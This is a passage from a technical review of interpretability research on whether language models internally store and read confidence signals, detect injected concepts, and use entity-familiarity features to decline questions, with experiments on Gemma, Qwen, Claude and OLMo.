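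The steering vector was the average activation on 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" minus the average on 25 it had rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. On the just-in-time account, the newline would hold at most a record of the answer, so steering there should have very little effect.

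Patching tests whether the newline's state is enough to produce a rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position. At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this is less informative because the colon's state there feeds directly into the output.

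Noising tests whether the newline is needed for the confidence ratings. Replacing its activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials removes information specific to the question. The replacement partly disrupted the ratings, so the newline normally contributes to them, though other routes can partly compensate for its loss.

These three results don't rule out that the newline holds a compressed copy of the answer, which later layers then evaluate. To test this, the researchers moved the newline's activations from one question to another matched for length. Any transplanted activations might disrupt the rating, so they compared donors with the same confidence as the recipient against donors with the opposite confidence. Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence recipients,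 by more than same-confidence donors did. The recipient's question and answer stayed the same throughout, so the newline must hold something that means "likely right" or "likely wrong" across different questions.

The swap can't show what that evaluation is based on. A donor question about an obscure award might transfer only unfamiliarity, which accounts for much of what correctness probes detect.

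### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the signal travels, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens across twelve neighbouring layers at a time and counted how many ratings changed. They used a shorter prompt, with a rating from 0 to 9 and few tokens between the newline and the final colon.

Stopping the final colon from reading the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than stopping it from reading the control token. Stopping the colon from reading the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the newline from reading the answer changed about 20%, but in earlier layers, 22 to 28. The order of these layers suggests that the newline first reads information from the answer, and the final colon then reads it from the newline several layers later.

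The blocking result rules out a calculation done from scratch at the final colon. It is weaker evidence against a calculation done on request, because the instruction tokens also come after the answer and can read it. In the original ten-class prompt, which has more than a hundred such tokens, cutting only the link from the final colon to the newline had no effect, apparently because the signal could still reach the colon through the instructions. Cutting the links from all later tokens to the newline changed 20% of ratings.

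Two further cuts give a rough idea of how much information passes through the newline. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of ratings changed, compared with 40% when only the newline could read it. The newline therefore relays a good part of the information but far from all of it, and the researchers regard cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

The pattern for the newline largely held in Qwen 2.5 7B, with a scale from 0 to 100, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

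### More than the probability of the answer

A stored signal could still be first-order if the newline only records how probable the answer's tokens were. However, the average log-probability of those tokens explained only 8.4% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and six different summaries of the log-probabilities together explained 10%. The newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

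Interventions on the colon just before the answer support the same conclusion. The final state at that colon sets the probabilities for the answer's first token, so a rating based on those probabilities should depend on that state. But steering, patching and noising at the colon had no effect on the rating.

The 38% figure probably overstates how much of this information the rating draws on, because it was measured at layer 40, whereas changes at the newline had the most influence at layers 21 to 26. Some of the information may have formed too late to affect the rating. Gemma's stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities, but it predicted whether answers were right slightly less well than the average log-probability did (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

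### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons in writing has many more places to store an evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues tested Magistral Small, Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, which has 40 layers. After they corrupted the question and the whole response, restoring the newline recovered a substantial part of the confidence, as in Gemma. But noising the newline had no more effect than the control. Probes detected information about the eventual rating throughout the reasoning. This information increased towards the last reasoning token, where it was about as strong as at the newline. The final colon could presumably read the reasoning directly when the newline was unavailable. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which leaves little variation to study.

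A model may have that information without using it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and hides the reasoning from the confidence tokens by blocking attention, so every token keeps its position. If confidence depended on the reasoning, it should fall steadily as more of the reasoning is hidden. Instead, in every model, confidence turned upwards when all of the reasoning was hidden. The paper concludes that none of the models consistently relies on the content of its reasoning when it states a confidence. This doesn't contradict the Magistral results, which come from a different model and different tasks.

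### Does the stored signal detect errors?

If the newline holds a second-order evaluation, that evaluation should sometimes conflict with the answer the model has just given. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing Gemma its own answer, asking whether it was correct (Y or N), and then asking for the answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. Gemma answered Y for 98% of its right answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones.

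The 1,764 wrong answers are the most informative cases, because correctness alone can't explain why Gemma accepted some and rejected others. The table gives the AUROC for predicting Gemma's verdict on these answers.

| Predictor | AUROC on wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 0.72 |
| Probe on the newline at layer 30 | 0.96 |

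The newline comes before the request to verify, so Gemma's activations largely determined its verdict before it was asked for one. Predicting the verdict this early is impressive, but it doesn't show that Gemma detects errors well, since the model still accepted most of its mistakes.

The probe could also predict which corrections would succeed, but only weakly. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers and got about a third of those right. A probe on the newline predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's visible behaviour predicted this no better than guessing. The researchers see this as a sign that the newline encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error, but any such signal is faint in Gemma. The AUROC was somewhat higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.68.

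The causal test measured sensitivity with d′, which is 0 when the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the model better distinguishes them. Corrupting the answer cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Replacing the newline's state with an average had no effect alone. It lowered d′ only when the researchers also removed the state at the answer's last token. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 without the last token's state and 0.31 without both. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so the newline is sufficient for much of the error detection but not necessary.

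This argument still has a gap, because restoring the newline may also restore some information about which answer Gemma gave, and later layers could then make a new judgment of that answer. The swap experiment addressed this concern for confidence ratings, and a similar swap for the Y or N verdict would help here. The postdecisional model could also explain the errors that Gemma does detect.

### Why stated confidence runs too high

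Models often claim high confidence in wrong answers, which is odd if they store a useful evaluation. This may be because the parts of the network that write the confidence rating add a bias of their own. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for those parts in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. At the position where the model outputs its rating, they subtracted the score for low numbers from the score for high ones. They then collected cases where the model was confidently wrong and where replacing its answer with the correct one made this difference drop sharply.

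The score depended on a small set of components, mostly MLPs and a few attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each network removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components were much the same across three question sets.

The most informative control compared different replacements for the model's answer. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen said "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". Over many such cases, substituting the correct answer lowered the score by 8.5, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" lowered it by 7.7, and an absurd one such as "board game" lowered it by 8.7. These components raise confidence in the answer the model gave, and they respond about equally to true and false replacements.

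That conclusion holds for the cases Zhao and colleagues selected, which they chose because the truth lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the truth raised it, the same method found a completely different set of top components, so correctness may still affect confidence somewhere in the network. Weakening the components that inflate confidence reduced Llama's calibration error on one question set from 0.57 to 0.02, though better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

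Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, infer instead that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to read it out when it states its confidence as a number. They worked with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction).

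Right angles between probes are limited evidence that the probes measure different things. If two entries in the activation vector always have the same value, one probe can read the first entry and another the second. Their directions are then at right angles, but they give identical scores. Kumaran and colleagues also rely on near-zero similarity to argue that their error-detection signal is independent of question difficulty, so their argument has the same limitation.

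The way a user asks a model for its confidence can change how that confidence relates to accuracy inside the network. Miao and Ungar subtracted average activations to get one direction for high stated confidence and another for high accuracy. When Qwen only rated its chances, without solving the problem, the two directions were slightly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. A model that rates its chances without answering has no post-answer state to read, so stated confidence can't come only from that state.

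Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to make a model use information it already had but wasn't using. Qwen3-4B solved maths problems and ended each response with a yes or no for whether it was confident. The final word was yes 97.5% of the time. A probe at layer 18, applied to the tokens between the answer and that final word, estimated the probability that a "yes" would be wrong. Whenever the estimate reached 50%, the researchers rescaled the outputs of attention heads in layers 19 to 22. This changed 82% of the mistaken yeses to noes, along with 11% of the justified ones. The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.90. In Gemma3-4B, the method corrected only 53% of the mistaken yeses.

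Li and colleagues trained their probe on correct and incorrect answers and let its output control the heads, so their result doesn't show that the model normally works this way. It does show that, at least in Qwen, the shortfall was in using information about the error. That information was available before the final word, with layers remaining that could have used it, but the unaltered model still mostly answered yes. Together with the work on inflated confidence, this makes it plausible that the network stores an evaluation near the answer, and that later components read only part of it while raising the stated confidence. No experiment has yet traced both processes in the same model.

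### Does attention retrieve something about the model itself?

The blocking and swap experiments show that later tokens read a signal at the newline and that this signal helps set the rating, which supports part of Ackerman's fourth claim. The experiments don't show that models learn this from post-training, because all the tested models had already been post-trained. It is also uncertain whether models use the signal to abstain, since a model normally has to decline before any post-answer state exists.

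It is less clear whether the signal is specific to the model's own answers. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge wrong answers written by GPT-4o and labelled as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's plausible ones, 11% of its easier ones and 2% of its unrelated ones. A probe trained on the newline after Gemma's own answers still predicted Gemma's verdicts on the easier false answers with an AUROC of 0.84. Much of the stored signal seems to measure how well an answer fits the question, whoever wrote it. Gemma's own errors are probably the hardest for it to detect because the knowledge that produced them also makes them look right.

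Retrieval from the newline counts as introspective access in the weak sense. Changing that internal state changes the reported confidence while the question and answer stay the same, so the report depends on that state and not only on the text. The stronger test proposed by Song and colleagues is whether the model does better than an outsider with no more computation. The error-detection study included a text-only classifier, which predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.56, but it used little more than word counts and answer length. A second language model reading the same question and answer would be a much stronger baseline. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense, and they have not yet identified the attention heads that carry the signal from the newline to the rating.

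## Can later layers notice a change made in earlier ones?

When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the newline after its answer, its confidence ratings changed, but they didn't ask the model whether it had noticed anything. Noticing would be a more demanding kind of monitoring, because later layers would have to detect that an earlier state didn't fit the context and use that to produce an answer.

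Concept injection tests whether later layers can notice a change made in earlier ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models just before they answered a prompt such as "Tell me about bread". He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations at one layer, at a chosen strength, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

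### Noticing and naming

A model that correctly names the concept gives only weak evidence that it noticed the change, because steering with a "bread" vector makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. The model could start a sentence with "The thought is about" because that fits the prompt, then finish with the word that steering had made most likely.

Noticing the injection is harder to explain this way, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". To answer correctly, the network needs an internal difference between injection trials and normal ones that affects whether it says yes or no. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, because after mentioning it the model could infer the injection from its own words. In one reply, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters"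 for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models in the study. They noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way up the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, which puts the true false alarm rate below roughly 3%. The models usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made them ramble about the concept or write nonsense.

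Lindsey ran several controls on Opus 4.1:

- Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions with the answer "no" did not produce more yeses.
- The model might claim a detection just to get a chance to talk about bread. But when the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked after answering no, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.
- Random vectors, which stand for nothing in particular, had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100.
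- When the question was only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

The last result suggests that the ability depends heavily on the prompt.

### Did the model mean to say that?

Lindsey's prefill test comes closer to what models do in ordinary use. Users can prefill a model's reply by writing part of it themselves, and the model continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, models usually said it was an accident.

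When he also injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector for a different word had a smaller effect, and injecting "bread" only after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended on states from before the word appeared.

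This resembles a confidence judgment. To tell whether it meant to say "bread", a model needs to estimate how likely it was to say that word, and log-probability confidence is the same kind of estimate. Lindsey suggests that attention heads may compare the word in the reply with the network's earlier prediction for that position.

The test doesn't fully establish this, though. The injection may have changed the model's impression of the sentence, so that bread seemed a natural association when the model recomputed its response. Lindsey treats recomputing the response and consulting a stored intention as two ends of a spectrum, and the model could be doing something in between. Injection worked best in this test at a layer slightly over halfway up, and was ineffective at the layer that worked best for detection, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

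### Causal bypassing

An intervention can cause an accurate report by a path that doesn't pass through the state the report describes, which Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call causal bypassing. Suppose a researcher steers a model with a "high confidence" vector just before it rates its answer. If the vector directly raises the logit of "certain", the rating will go up even if no layer has read the model's confidence. The same thing can happen when a model correctly names an injected concept.

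*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Morris and Plunkett consider the detection part of concept injection the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct link to the idea of having been injected. Detection could still bypass the state if injected vectors push the answer towards "yes" for some other reason. The paper also describes an experiment in which Victor Godet found that steering Mistral-22B made "yes" more likely by about as much for questions like whether 1 + 1 = 3 as for the question about injection. But the model also beat chance on a version of the task that had no yes-or-no answer.

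*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested for this bias with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections depending on the layer, and Llama between 4% and 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. The models showed little bias towards yes on simple factual questions, but a good deal on questions framed like the injection experiment. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. It also agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16% of coherent replies.

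The models also often claimed, without evidence, that a different model had received an injection. At many layers, they claimed this as often as they claimed to have received one themselves. At the remaining layers, they made the claim more often about themselves, and in an earlier version of the paper Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. They became less sure after finding that longer prompts lowered detection even when the question was about the model itself, so prompt length may explain much of the gap. They still conclude that the models detect injections at some layers, because the correct claim was more common there than any of the absurd ones.

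Macar and colleagues give a different argument against a simple bias. If detection depended on a single direction that pushes the answer towards yes, and the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, pushed towards yes, then B − A would have to push towards no. They tried both differences for 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B often detects. Both triggered detection in 23% of these pairs, compared with 3% of pairs of concepts that the model rarely detects. A single direction can't explain those cases, although a bias towards yes could still contribute to the others.

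Another possible explanation is that the model answers yes because the prompt is improbable, without reading anything about its own state. Steering a model towards bread makes it predict text about bread, so the actual prompt, about neural networks and experiments, becomes improbable. According to Macar and colleagues, the earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper called this probability matching and found evidence that it explains some but not all of the behaviour.

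### A circuit that stops the model from saying no

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and ran 100 trials for each. Gemma detected 38% of the injections on average, with no false alarms on the control trials. The rate varied by concept, and Gemma detected garlic every time and chocolate 99% of the time, but never silk, mirrors or irony. The absence of false alarms depended on details of the prompt, which gave each trial a number from 1 to 10. Some higher numbers reliably caused false alarms. When the prompt said "Trial 30", for example, Gemma reported a thought about apples.

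To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39% to 24%. No individual attention head made much difference. They then analysed the MLPs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation with many separate features, each active on only some inputs. Two groups of features explain much of the result.

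Gate features push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, so "No" is the default answer. Evidence carriers respond to the injection and suppress the gates. Each carrier responds to change in its own preferred direction, and some carriers have a clear subject. For example, one for geological terms responds to the concept of granite. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and they are most concentrated at layer 38, directly after the injection. The gates are in layers 45 to 61.

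A simplified version with one direction shows why the network needs both groups. Let x be the size of the injected change, which may be positive or negative. One carrier outputs max(0, x) and another outputs max(0, −x). The gate starts at 2 and subtracts both:

gate = max(0, 2 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

Without an injection, x is 0 and the gate is at 2. At x = 1.5 or x = −1.5, the gate falls to 0.5. If the model answers "No" whenever the gate is above 1, it can detect a change in either direction. A weighted sum of the activations could not do this, because reversing a change that lowered the sum would raise it. The most influential gate in Gemma behaves roughly like this, with its activity falling as the injection gets stronger in either direction.

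Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing its parts. When they kept the top-ranked gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection levels in a normal run, with nothing else changed, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it. The features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection mainly because the default "No" has weakened, not because the injected vector promotes "Yes".

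This makes bypassing less likely, because it shows part of the path from the injected state to the answer. The account is still incomplete, since no small set of evidence carriers is necessary for detection and it isn't clear what the attention layers contribute as a group.

### A separate mechanism for naming

The circuit that detects an injection contributes much less to naming it. Macar and colleagues tested naming on its own by starting Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and letting Gemma finish the sentence. Keeping the gates at their normal level lowered correct naming only from 58% to 46%. Detection worked best when the injection was in the middle layers, while naming improved as the injection moved towards the late layers, where steering affects the next word most directly.

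Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that detection carries almost no information about the concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models' guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injection. If the models had partial access to the concept, they should often have named something related to it.

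Three further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. In the first, the researchers put the concept word into Qwen's earlier turn, where it had originally written only "Ok". This hint raised correct naming by up to 18 points but detection by at most 11, and it caused no false alarms without an injection. In the second, they stopped steering before Qwen began to reply. Detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the later layers. The third measured when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35, apparently because continued steering takes time to displace "apple".

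The concept-word experiment is also some evidence against an explanation based on odd text, since a stray "Bread" in the model's own turn is odd but did not by itself lead the model to make a claim.

### Signals that fade before the output

These experiments mostly kept the injection going while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied it to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether the model had received an injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from stored activations that the model read through attention at later tokens. This is the route in Ackerman's fourth claim.

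In the model's final output, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. The researchers then examined earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to show which token the network would favour if it stopped at that layer. A difference between runs with and without an injection appeared at about layer 48 of 64. It peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

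Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on normal trials. With unrelated questions, injections tended to favour "no" in most layers, so a general push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the result.

The prompt determined how much of this signal reached the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explained how a transformer can read its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without an injection. But the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, where chance is 50%. In the Qwen model, asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient worked better than accurately describing the injection.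 The vaguer question is also easier to answer without any monitoring, because the injection itself makes a concept more salient.

The stored states also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. This would be 3.17 bits if every choice were right. The mutual information read from the layers near the end was 0.61 bits with the basic prompt, 1.05 with the explanatory document and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. Even with that prompt, the model never identified cats or bread.

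This does not necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection carries no information about content. They reply that steering can leave traces of a concept in the stored activations that the detection mechanism cannot access, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their experiment supports the claim that information about an earlier disturbance persists and reaches later tokens more strongly than the claim that the model recognises what the disturbance was.

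As with Qwen3-4B's unwarranted confidence in its maths answers, the model's output understates what its activations contain.

### Which training makes the difference?

Lindsey found that base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Gemma's base model did the same, claiming one on about 40% of trials either way. To find which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested the checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers release one after each stage. They scored each checkpoint by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a model that guesses or always says no scores zero.

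After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo scored −11.5 points, meaning it reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. The score may be negative partly because the grader counted incoherent replies as failures to detect. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the score rose to +9.8 and false alarms fell to almost zero.

For each pair of responses, call the preferred one w and the rejected one l, and let Δ be the log-probability of a response under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The loss for one pair is

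loss = −log σ(β(Δw − Δl))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. At the start both Δs are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.31 once the preferred response has gained 10 more units of log-probability than the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning only makes the example response more likely, whereas DPO depends on the difference between the two.

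To test whether this contrast matters, the researchers trained the fine-tuned checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways.

| Further training of OLMo | Detection minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with randomly swapped labels | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | −13.5 |
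| Supervised fine-tuning on rejected responses | −16.2 |
| DPO with every label reversed | −21.8 |

The model must be trained on pairs with consistent labels, since supervised fine-tuning on good responses alone left the score below zero. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Removing any one subject, such as maths, code or safety, left a score of at least +8.3, and training on a single subject gave scores between +3.8 and +14.9.

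DPO may, among other things, make the model reliably answer "No" by default, which fits with Gemma's main gate responding much more weakly in the base model. But a default "No" alone would score zero, so the training also makes the answers depend on the injection. Macar and colleagues did not find out how. The effect is also fragile. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, OLMo's score was about zero. Applying DPO to Gemma's base model gave at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's released version, so other parts of Google's training probably matter too. These results don't show how post-training affects confidence signals, which may have a different origin.

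Models can detect changes considerably better than their default behaviour suggests. Weakening Gemma's refusal behaviour raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations at every token raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no false alarms. In work that Macar and colleagues summarise, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering. Their best result on new concepts was 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming, with no false alarms.

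These results show that later layers can be trained to report changes in earlier ones very reliably. They are weaker evidence about what models do without this training, because fine-tuning may create a mechanism just for this task. The single-vector result is better evidence on that question, because one vector has little room to encode a new mechanism and the layers that mattered for detection stayed much the same.

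### Is a planted concept like low confidence?

Gemma's detection circuit has much the same structure as the one in Ackerman's second claim. Features in one set of layers respond to an internal state, and features several layers later turn their output into a choice between two answers. The injection at layer 37 is only eight layers before the most important gate, at layer 45. Gemma's stored confidence takes effect early enough that a similar mechanism could fit in the remaining layers.

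However, the circuit may respond to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could only choose between an injection and nothing, they often reported an injection. When they could also choose "manipulated by the prompt", Llama's answers were near chance and favoured injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

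This matters less for confidence, since a model can decline a question without knowing why its internal state suggests trouble or being able to name what that state contains. The greater difficulty is that low confidence is the normal state for a network reading a question about an obscure award, so a detector of states that don't fit the context would have nothing to detect. Abstention also needs a graded signal that tracks the chance of being right, and nobody has shown that the evidence carriers or gates provide one.

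One finding hints at a connection between detecting planted concepts and confidence. Macar and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the concepts Gemma rarely detects from the average of those it often detects. The resulting direction promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and suppresses words such as "confused" and "ambiguous", so they suggest that it captures something like confidence. But it explains only about 31% of the variation in which planted concepts Gemma detects, and it hasn't been linked to whether Gemma's own answers are right.

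The injection results also count against Ackerman's suggestion that later layers read the length of earlier vectors, at least for this kind of monitoring. Macar and colleagues found that the length of the injected vector doesn't explain why Gemma detects some concepts and not others. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, random noise of the same length as a concept vector had almost no effect on the answer.

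Lindsey also points to an earlier case study in which the mechanism that detected whether a person or thing was familiar to a model appeared to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about them. Such a model could decline a question about someone because the name was unfamiliar, without any later layer checking whether retrieval had succeeded.

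## Does post-training create the confidence signal or put an existing one to use?

A model that declines a question because the name in it is unfamiliar needs a signal of familiarity and a link from that signal to the words "I don't know". Ackerman's first claim is that post-training creates the signal, but it might only link an existing signal to those words. The newline experiments used only post-trained models, so settling this requires comparing them with base models.

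### Three things training could change

Let s be an internal signal that is high when the model knows the answer. Let A be the logit of the first word of "I don't know" minus the logit of the best answer. A simple link between the two would be

A = b − k·s

where k is how strongly the signal affects the decision and b is the general tendency to decline. Post-training could change any of the three terms on the right:

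- **Creation:** training builds s, which did not separate known from unknown questions in the base model.
- **Connection:** the base model already has s, but k is close to zero until training raises it.
- **Threshold:** the base model has both the signal and the link, and training only raises b and teaches the polite wording.

These accounts make different predictions about a base model and its post-trained version.

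| Account | Signal in the base model | Base model's chance of declining | Steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Absent | The same for known and unknown names | Little effect |
| Connection | Present | The same for known and unknown names | Changes refusals |
| Threshold | Present | Higher for unknown names | Changes refusals |

The connection and threshold accounts are easy to confuse because, on either one, a base model may almost never decline. Suppose s is 4 for a famous name and 0 for an unknown one, and the post-trained model has k = 1 and b = 1.5. If the model can only decline or give its best answer, it declines 82% of questions about the unknown name and 8% of those about the famous one. On the threshold account, the base model might have the same k but b = −3, so it would decline 4.7% and 0.09% of the time. On the connection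 account, with k = 0 and b = −3, it would decline 4.7% of the time for both names. Counting refusals in a small sample could easily miss this difference, but it would be clear from the probabilities, whose ratio is about 50 to 1 on the threshold account and 1 to 1 on the connection account.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a familiarity signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

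They then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find what differed inside the network. An SAE is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction in the residual stream, each a is that feature's activity on the current token, and c is a constant. Training an SAE minimises the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty for every active feature, so only a few features are active on any one token. This often makes them easier to interpret than the raw numbers in x. Researchers can also use a feature's direction to steer the model.

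Ferrando and colleagues measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown entities' names, and used the difference as its score. For example, a feature active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for players. If the same feature were active on 50% of unknown songs and 20% of known ones, it would score only 0.30 for songs. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity, so a feature that worked only for players would not rank highly. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

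The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the smaller model. The known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature was active on Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and on "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active 53% to 76% of the time across the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, and the known-entity feature 6% to 22% of the time. The features don't seem to measure only how surprising the text is, even though unfamiliar names are harder to predict. On ordinary web text, their activity had a correlation below 0.07 with the probability of the token.

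The next test bears on training because Ferrando and colleagues took features from SAEs fitted to the base model and used them to steer the post-trained chat model as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly and could turn a refusal about Wilson Brown into an invented answer. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers stopped every layer from writing along the unknown-entity direction.

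This is good evidence against the creation account for familiarity, because a direction from the base model affects refusals in the chat model. The researchers suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The result doesn't distinguish the connection account from the threshold account, because both assume the signal already exists. Steering the base model too would help distinguish them, since only the threshold account predicts that "I don't know" would become more likely there.

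The steering was also very strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vectors. Its effects were erratic. Without steering, the smaller Gemma said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, was born in Berlin. With steering, it declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama, where the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a familiarity direction can steer refusals, but cautions that this doesn't show that a model's normal refusals depend on it. The removal experiment is some evidence that they do, at least in the smaller Gemma.

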